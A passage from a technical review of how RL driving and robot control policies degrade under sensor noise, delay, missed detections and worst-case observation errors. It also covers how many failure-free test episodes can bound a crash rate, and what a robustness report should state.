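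Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that the predictor takes 52 milliseconds per reading, which they call minimal overhead. A simulator that waits for the policy to finish does not count that time, but it would add delay on a real road.

Small differences between MetaDrive results may not be reliable. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated one training configuration and found "catastrophe rates" between 8% and 50% across seeds on its easiest map. On the hardest map, a difference of 12.2 percentage points between two methods was about as large as the variation between repeats. *Seeing Before Colliding* found that, with MetaDrive's default of 100 scenarios, test seeds could repeat roads from training. Two methods had the same catastrophe rate of about 40% before a correction, but their rates differed after it.

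Other studies measure changes in the policy's actions rather than collisions. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), random errors of up to 0.05 shifted the proposed method's actions by at most 0.15, but sometimes shifted a competing method's actions by more than 0.2. Whether a shift of that size causes a crash depends on the traffic at that moment.

*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) added noise to the car's measurements of its own motion. All agents completed laps at 2% noise, a third did at 4%, and none could drive above 6%. The agents tolerated image noise of up to 10% but never finished a lap at 20%. Performance also dropped significantly when the noise covered only the pixels that an analysis method had singled out, at most 5% of the image, so the share of pixels affected is a poor measure of how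 much information the noise destroys.

Weather tests in CARLA fall between sensor noise and a change of road. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies at noon in clear weather and tested them in rain and at sunset. The scene looked different, although the camera worked correctly.

### The Duckietown delay test

Duckietown is a miniature town for small self-driving robots. In *Testing Real-Time Reinforcement Learning in Duckiematrix*, Gagné-Labelle, Sasseville and Bosteels (2025) inserted a fixed delay between a simulated Duckietown robot's observation and its action. Their report is a self-published blog post that resembles a student project and was not peer reviewed. They trained SAC for 200 episodes at each delay, once with only the observation as input and once with the previous action added. The table gives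 the mean returns in evaluation episodes with the same delay as in training.

| Delay | Observation only | With previous action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 13.98 | 14.81 |
| 0.033 s | 12.71 | 15.37 |
| 0.05 s | 13.38 | 15.45 |
| 0.1 s | −2.03 | 12.17 |
| 0.5 s | 19.11 | 27.77 |
| 1.0 s | −0.98 | −0.99 |

Adding the previous action to the agent's input helped at every delay up to half a second, which fits augmented-state theory. The results are too erratic to tell at what delay driving becomes impossible. Both agents did best at 0.5 seconds, and the three researchers say they have not ruled out chance or a bug. The failure at 0.1 seconds is also odd, because that agent's return had reached 12.18 during training but its final policy scored −2.03. At one second, episodes ended after 6 to 11 steps, so the agents gathered very little experience in 200 episodes.

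The peak may occur because a longer delay also lets the robot drive further between decisions. If so, 2,000 steps would cover more simulated time at a delay of 0.5 seconds than at 0.01, and the returns in different rows would not be comparable. The post does not describe the control rate in enough detail to settle this.

Gagné-Labelle and colleagues also varied the delay from step to step. As the average delay rose, agents did worst under distributions with occasional very long delays, but each condition had only one training run. They studied delay because a network takes time to choose an action, which they measured at 0.42 milliseconds on average. The delays in the table are at least 24 times as long as that, though a full system also needs time for its camera, communication and motors.

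### Command delay in CARLA

*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) tests a camera-based driving policy with delayed commands in two CARLA towns. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, collisions occurred in at most 3 of 12 runs per configuration. At 200 milliseconds, collisions occurred in 10 to 12 of the 12 runs, and almost no run completed its route. Weng and Yun estimate that performance drops sharply at about 150 milliseconds.

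For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, however, they also lengthened the time between decisions to match the delay. At 200 milliseconds, the policy sent 5 commands a second instead of 20. The delay and the lower command rate could therefore each have caused some of the crashes. Sandha's HalfCheetah test had the same flaw.

*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using a planner that learned mainly from video and recorded drives, not by reinforcement learning. The planner drove 220 CARLA routes three times at each delay. Its success rate was 56.4% without delay, 52.1% at 100 milliseconds, 16.7% at 500 and 0.9% at 1,000. The time between decisions again grew with the delay, but the planner normally decides every 100 milliseconds, so a delay of that length did not change the interval. The loss of about four points at 100 milliseconds therefore reflects the delay alone.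 It is small, although success fell in all three repetitions. The paper does not give collision rates for these runs.

A late decision does less harm if another controller keeps driving in the meantime. *LAVQA* (2025) uses CARLA to simulate late decisions by a remote human operator. The car's own planner stays in control until the decision arrives.

There is much less evidence from full-size vehicles. *LIDAR-AD* (2026) put its policy on an instrumented vehicle but reports quantitative driving results only from simulators, where it varied traffic density and road layout.

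### How far a car travels during a delay

A car travelling at $v = 30$ metres per second (108 km/h) follows another with a gap of two seconds, or 60 metres. If a new command takes effect after a delay $L$, the car travels $vL$ in the meantime. The last column compares this distance with the 15-metre gap left when another car cuts in.

| Delay | Distance travelled | Share of a 60 m gap | Share of a 15 m gap |
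|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1.5 m | 2.5% | 10% |
| 200 ms | 6 m | 10% | 40% |
| 1 s | 30 m | 50% | 200% |

The gap does not shrink while both cars hold the same speed. It matters when the car in front brakes. Weng and Yun give the stopping distance as

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} + vL$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the strongest braking. If both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, each needs 56 metres to stop, and the follower loses only $vL$ of its gap. With a one-second delay, 30 of the 60 metres remain. If the follower can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 19 metres, which leaves 11. After the cut-in, a one-second delay causes a crash even with equal brakes.

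This arithmetic doesn't explain the sharp drop in performance in Weng and Yun's towns. At an urban speed of 10 metres per second, a car travels only 2 metres during a 200-millisecond delay. Steering probably matters more there, since correcting course too late can make the car swing from side to side.

Highway-env cannot test the two shorter delays with a simple queue of commands, because even a one-step delay costs 30 metres.

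Keeping a larger safety margin is one remedy for a known delay. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tested a safety shield, a program that overrides dangerous commands, at a CARLA intersection where it received the other car's position late. The shield braked earlier as the delay grew, because it allowed for the worst the other driver could have done during the delay.

### Missed and invented vehicles

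Gaussian noise on a list of vehicles shifts each car slightly but usually doesn't change how many are listed. A real camera or lidar system has to build that list by detecting the vehicles in each frame and tracking them from one frame to the next. It can miss a car behind a truck, report one that isn't there, or swap the identities of two cars.

Highway-env lists the nearest cars in order of distance, so if the closest one is missed, the next car moves up into its row and the observation shows a clear road where there is a vehicle. A falsely detected car can make the policy brake unnecessarily, which is dangerous if another vehicle is following closely.

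These errors also tend to last for several frames. Suppose a detector misses a certain car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.1%. If each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame because a truck still blocks the view, the chance is 8.1%. Averaging a few frames would remove most of the independent misses but not the long ones.

Noise on MetaDrive's distance readings comes closer to this problem because it creates false obstacles, but it practically never hides a nearby car. On an empty road, all 120 readings in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's setup are 1. With a noise level of 0.1, each has a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, which looks like an obstacle within 40 metres. About three readings per step would therefore show false obstacles, scattered around the car and in different directions each time. To hide a real car at 25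 metres, the noise would have to raise every reading in that car's direction from 0.5 to 1, an error of five standard deviations in each.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they tested only Gaussian noise and that more realistic sensor faults still need testing. *REINS* also omits hidden vehicles, identity swaps and map errors. It does include dropped frames, but a planner can tell when a frame is missing, whereas it has no such sign that a car is missing from a frame that arrives on time.

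## What a degradation curve says about deployment safety

Suppose a policy keeps nearly all of its return up to a noise level of 0.1, and the sensors on the real machine are never noisier than that. To conclude that the policy is safe to install, we must assume that return falls whenever the machine does something dangerous, and that the test had enough episodes to reveal rare failures. We must also assume that the real sensor errors resemble the random ones in the simulator, and that a level of 0.1 means the same thing in both places. Each of these assumptions can be false even when the curve is correct.

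### Success at the arm's expense

Chen and colleagues gave a simulated Franka robot arm eight seconds to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. They tested fourteen conditions, each of which pushed one property, such as handle friction, cabinet mass or action delay, beyond its training range. They also recorded a cost tied to the arm's joint limits, with a budget of 20 per episode.

A curve of success rates would not separate DR-PPO from SPiDR-PPO, because both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. Both methods train PPO with randomized physics, but SPiDR-PPO also penalizes the joint cost during training and increases the penalty where its simulated variants predict different next states. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint-cost budget in 84% of episodes, and DR-PPO in none.

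DR-PPO trains without the cost constraint, so its exceeding the budget was not a malfunction. The 0% score also does not show how far it went over, because an arm that ends every run with a cost of 21 scores the same as one that ends every run with a cost of 200.

SPiDR-PPO's 84% also needs careful interpretation. The budget in Chen and colleagues' formulation of safe learning limits the average cost across episodes. A policy that has a cost of 10 in 84% of episodes and 70 in the rest averages 19.6, which satisfies the constraint but exceeds the budget in about one run in six. If one bad run can damage an arm, the share of episodes over the limit matters more than the average.

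The humanoid results may not make the same point, because the score and the survival rate come from different conditions. On the Unitree G1, the two policies with the highest scores survived the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes with action delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues calculated the score from five changes beyond the training range, only one of which is a longer delay.

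As a rough calculation, suppose a policy under delay has a constant chance of falling at every moment and survives 20 seconds in a quarter of episodes. Its average episode lasts 10.8 seconds, so it collects about 54% of the reward it would earn by staying up. If the other four changes did it no harm, its average score over all five would still be about 91% of normal. The average therefore hides falls that are visible in the return under delay. When Chen and colleagues looked at delay alone, SPiDR-PPO led in both return and survival.

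Training may also explain part of the gap, since two of the five humanoid methods, standard PPO and RAMU-PPO, were trained without randomized conditions. The humanoid result therefore mainly shows the risk of averaging over different disturbances, while the drawer result shows that a success rate can miss a hazard completely. Similarly, the returns of Toadere's highway agents differed by 3%, but their crash rates differed by a factor of more than three.

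Better measures are already available. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a library for testing policies under worst-case observation errors. The library can count safety violations and early terminations, and average over just the worst episodes, but the paper's main results table gives only the area under the return curve.

### Failures too rare for the test

Rare failures barely change the mean return. If returns are never negative and one drive in a thousand ends in a crash, the crashes lower the mean by at most 0.1%, far less than the usual difference between two training runs. Counting failures separately solves this problem, but the number of episodes limits what we can conclude from the count.

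Suppose a policy has a true crash rate of $p$ per episode, and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no crash in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The largest crash rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | A test of this size |
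|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | Weng and Yun, each configuration |
| 20 | 14% | Chen and colleagues, one Hopper policy in one condition |
| 100 | 3.0% | Rodić, one policy at one noise level |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | Toadere, one policy in one traffic condition |

These bounds apply to a single trained policy, so episodes from policies trained with other seeds do not tighten them. They also apply to only one noise level at a time. Covering ten levels at once with the same overall confidence requires a higher bound for each level. With a simple correction, the bound for 100 episodes without a failure rises from 3.0% to 5.2%.

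A 3% crash rate per episode is very high for road driving. A 30-second drive in Highway-env at 30 metres per second covers 900 metres, so 100 drives cover 90 kilometres. An agent that completes all 100 without crashing could still crash once every 30 kilometres (19 miles) on average.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded for the RAND Corporation that autonomous vehicles would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the report, a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles requires 275 million miles without a failure at 95% confidence. The formula above gives the same result:

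$$\frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far. The required distance is inversely proportional to the benchmark death rate, which changes from year to year. A rate one fifth higher would still require about 229 million miles. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so a test that counts crashes can be far shorter. Showing that a car crashes less than once in 100,000 miles would take about 300,000 miles without a crash, or roughly 540,000 Highway-env drives.

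*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, includes two objections to Kalra and Paddock's assumptions. One contributor argues that nobody would put a vehicle on the road without good reasons to trust it beforehand, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to that confidence. The other objection concerns fleet size. The report's 8.8 billion miles would take 100 cars about 400 years, but 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years.

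A fleet of 100,000 cars would shorten the wait, but it would expose other road users to cars not yet shown to be safe. Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could demonstrate before release. After retraining, miles driven by the old network are also only indirect evidence about the new one.

Running half a million short drives is practical in a simple simulator, but the results bound the crash rate only in that simulator. Unless someone programs highway-env to hide cars behind trucks, even 275 million simulated miles will not include that situation. Beyond a certain number of episodes, the differences between the simulator and the road add more uncertainty than the limited sample size does.

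### Random errors and the worst ones

Gaussian noise rarely produces the combination of errors that would hurt a policy most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, compared random errors with the most harmful ones they could find, subject to the same size limit. The limit applies to each observed variable, on a scale set by its normal spread. These are the mean returns of standard PPO over 50 episodes:

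| Robot | Size limit | No errors | Random errors | Worst errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |

With random errors, Ant kept 93% of its return. With the worst errors found, it moved away from its goal, and HalfCheetah ran backwards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reports an even sharper contrast. The simulated Humanoid's return was 5,271 without errors, 5,648 with random errors and 884 with the worst ones. Testing this policy only with random noise would have suggested that errors of that size were harmless.

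The number of sensors helps to explain the gap. Suppose again that a motor command is a weighted sum of readings, this time with $d$ readings of equal weight $k$, each wrong by at most $\epsilon$. If all the errors push the command in the same direction, it is off by $\epsilon k d$. Uniform random errors mostly cancel, and their typical combined effect is $\epsilon k\sqrt{d/3}$. The ratio between the two is

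$$\frac{\epsilon k d}{\epsilon k \sqrt{d/3}} = \sqrt{3d}$$

For Hopper, which has 11 observed variables, the worst errors disturb the command about 6 times as much as typical random ones. For Humanoid, which has 376, the ratio is about 34. These figures are rough because they treat the network as a simple sum, which real networks are not. Still, random noise probably becomes a weaker test as a robot gains sensors, even if the noise on each sensor stays the same.

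Policies can also rank differently in random and worst-case tests. Zhang and colleagues included SA-PPO, which adds to PPO the penalty on differences between actions at neighbouring states. On HalfCheetah with random errors, standard PPO scored 5,486 and SA-PPO 3,619. With the worst errors found, standard PPO scored −660 and SA-PPO 3,028. An engineer who chose between them from a random-noise curve would have picked standard PPO, despite its much lower worst-case score. The order also reversed on Ant, but SA-PPO was ahead in both tests on Hopper and Walker2d.

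Worst-case results matter even when nobody is attacking the machine, because a calibration offset can push several readings in a harmful direction for an entire run. The offset is unlikely to match the most harmful combination exactly, so a worst-case return is a pessimistic forecast of ordinary operation. It is not a guaranteed lower bound, though, because a better search may find something worse. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the strongest earlier attack reduced Ant's return to 268, and their new attack reduced it to −872.

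"Random errors of the same size" is also an imprecise description. The Hopper policies in the 2020 and 2021 papers have the same noise-free return, 3,167, and the same limit on error size, so they are probably the same policy. Yet random errors reduced the return by 8% in the 2020 paper and by 34% in the 2021 paper. Each test had 50 episodes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The noise probably differed in another way, such as the shape of its distribution.

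Mohan and colleagues tested worst-case errors on two other tasks but did not test random noise, so their results cannot extend this comparison. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, DQN kept between 79% and 92% of its score under three kinds of worst-case error, averaged over error sizes up to 0.05, while SAC kept between 59% and 97%. On Highway-env, neither algorithm lost more than about 3%.

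A flat curve can be mistaken for robustness. In the same benchmark, PPO scored 28% to 47% higher on LunarLander under worst-case errors than without them. Mohan and colleagues warn against calling this robustness, because the policy had barely learned the task and the disturbances happened to help it.

On Highway-env, PPO's relative score was exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of error type and filter, including no filter. Two of those filters distorted the readings so badly that SAC lost between 68% and 85% of its score there. DQN's score shifted slightly in nearly every combination. PPO's score probably stayed the same because it chose the same actions whatever it observed. Sensor noise doesn't affect such a policy, but the policy also doesn't respond to the car in front. Running PPO once with meaningless readings would show whether it ignores what it observes.

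### Finding the real machine on the curve

A degradation curve is of little use for deployment if it has no points at the noise levels of real sensors, which is probably the case for Rodić's Highway-env curve. To avoid this, researchers have to measure noise and delay on the real machine.

Chen and colleagues did this for one task, in which a two-armed robot inserts a battery into a computer mouse. The arms are controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The group varied eight factors, most of them over four levels of increasing severity, and used logs from the real robot to mark where it operates on these scales. The robot's execution delay was 83 milliseconds and its command noise was 0.020 radians. Both values fall at the second level, so the test includes one milder level and two harsher ones for each.

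This arrangement makes the curve much easier to use. The first level is gentler than reality, so a good score there proves little. The third and fourth levels show how much could go wrong with the robot before performance drops. The score is still an indirect measure of success, because it reflects how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ends up in the mouse. A small tracking error at the wrong moment could leave the battery outside its slot.

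Chen and colleagues give no comparable measurements for the humanoid or the drawer arm. They took the training ranges for both from OmniH2O, the humanoid project that also supplied their combined Hopper test. The drawer test stops at a delay of 66.7 milliseconds, so if the drawer arm had the same 83-millisecond delay as the two-armed robot, the curve would not cover its normal operation.

A single measured value may also be too optimistic. On the library WiFi that Wikman and colleagues recorded, the median round trip took 8 milliseconds, but 1% of messages took more than 128. At 125 messages a second, that averages more than one very late message per second. An engineer who marked the median on a delay curve would place the robot near the mild end, even though the late messages could make it fall. The engineer should instead mark a range of delays up to the longest the system will accept,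 and report what the robot does when a message arrives later than that.

The installed system must also match the one tested to produce the curve, including any filters. One defence that Mohan and colleagues tested gave the policy the average of the last three readings instead of the latest one. Such a filter reduces noise but adds about one control step of delay. On LunarLander, it raised SAC's relative score from 0.59 to 0.75 under the most damaging errors. On Highway-env, where the errors had done no harm, it cut SAC's score from about 1.00 to 0.54.

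Finally, an operator needs to know which curve to consult. When a robot starts to perform badly, the cause could be noise, delay, a worn joint or several of these at once. Wibowo and colleagues describe identifying an unknown cause from interaction data as an open problem. Without separate monitoring of the sensors and timing, the operator may not notice that conditions have moved to a part of the curve where the policy fails.

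### What the curves are good for

Degradation curves are much more useful for identifying bad policies than for certifying good ones. Standard PPO's performance on HalfCheetah fell by 84% under observation noise of 0.10, a drop large enough to rule out running that policy on sensors with similar errors, without further statistical analysis. A few simulated runs revealed this problem without the risk of destroying a real robot.

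A modest number of episodes without a failure can make a serious flaw very unlikely. Suppose that before testing, an engineer thinks a policy has a 90% chance of failing only once in 10,000 episodes and a 10% chance of having a flaw that makes it fail once in 20. A flawed policy would complete 100 episodes without a failure only 0.6% of the time. If the policy does complete 100 episodes without a failure, the probability that it has the flaw falls from 10% to about 0.07% by Bayes' rule.

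The same 100 episodes can barely distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000, because a policy would complete all 100 without failing about 99% of the time at the first rate and 99.9% at the second. A developer can therefore use short simulated tests to discard fragile policies early and save the expensive tests for the policies that pass.

Curves are also useful for comparing methods, as long as the conclusions are limited to the conditions tested. Wibowo and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and A2C in a small grid world and found that the algorithms' ranking depended on which part of the environment was changed. They therefore recommend that a claim of robustness name the part of the loop that changed, the size and type of the change, and whether it came between training and use or while the agent was operating. A curve can support the claim that an agent is "robust to action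 delays of up to 60 milliseconds", but not the claim that it is "robust" in general.

A degradation curve can also show how much more delay a system can tolerate. In Weng and Yun's CARLA test, collisions were rare with delays of up to 100 milliseconds and almost certain at 200. Twelve runs per configuration are too few to establish a low crash rate at 100 milliseconds, but they show roughly where control breaks down. A team whose car has a delay of 50 milliseconds would know that another 50 is probably tolerable and another 150 is not. It could set an alarm at 80 milliseconds and have the car slow down when the delay exceeds that.

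Degradation curves can serve as evidence under existing safety standards. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a component failure, such as when a working sensor reaches its performance limits. Ordinary sensor noise and processing delay are hazards of this kind. Neither standard sets a noise level that a policy must withstand or a minimum AUDC.

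In a safety case, a degradation curve could support a specific claim, such as "the car keeps its lane with command delays of up to 100 milliseconds". To argue that the car is safe, the developer would also need evidence that the delay stays within that limit, that the simulator's steering behaves like the car's, and that the car stops safely if the delay exceeds the limit.

### What a report has to state

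A reader can use a degradation curve for a decision about a real machine if the report includes the following:

- the exact policy behind the curve, whether the results come from one network or an average of several, and every filter or safety layer that ran with it;
- the disturbances, delays and physical variations present in training;
- the variables that received noise, in physical units, with the shape of the distribution and how long each error lasted;
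- the delay in milliseconds, the length of a control step, and whether the policy kept its normal decision rate as the delay grew;
- the return at every tested level, including zero, in original units as well as any normalized score;
- the number of episodes and the number of each kind of failure at every level, with confidence limits;
- the noise and delay measured on the real machine, including rare extremes;
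- results for lasting, worst-case and combined errors, or a statement that nobody tested them.

Most of this fits into a short paragraph. Here is an invented example for a motorway controller:

> We tested one fixed policy, trained with command delays of 0 to 60 milliseconds, in 3,000 simulated drives of 30 seconds at each of four delays. It made ten decisions a second throughout and used no filter. The policy had no collisions at delays of 0, 50 or 100 milliseconds and 41 at 150. For each of the three shorter delays, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is 0.1% per drive. On the test car, the median delay was 45 milliseconds and the longest of 200,000 measured delays was 92 milliseconds. We did not test sensor noise or missed vehicles.

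The longest delay measured on the car is within the range that produced no collisions, and the first collisions appear at a delay more than 50 milliseconds longer. A collision rate of 0.1% per drive would still allow a crash every 900 kilometres at 30 metres per second. That guarantee is far too weak for a public road, but it could justify a trial on a closed track, where the team could test the sensors next.
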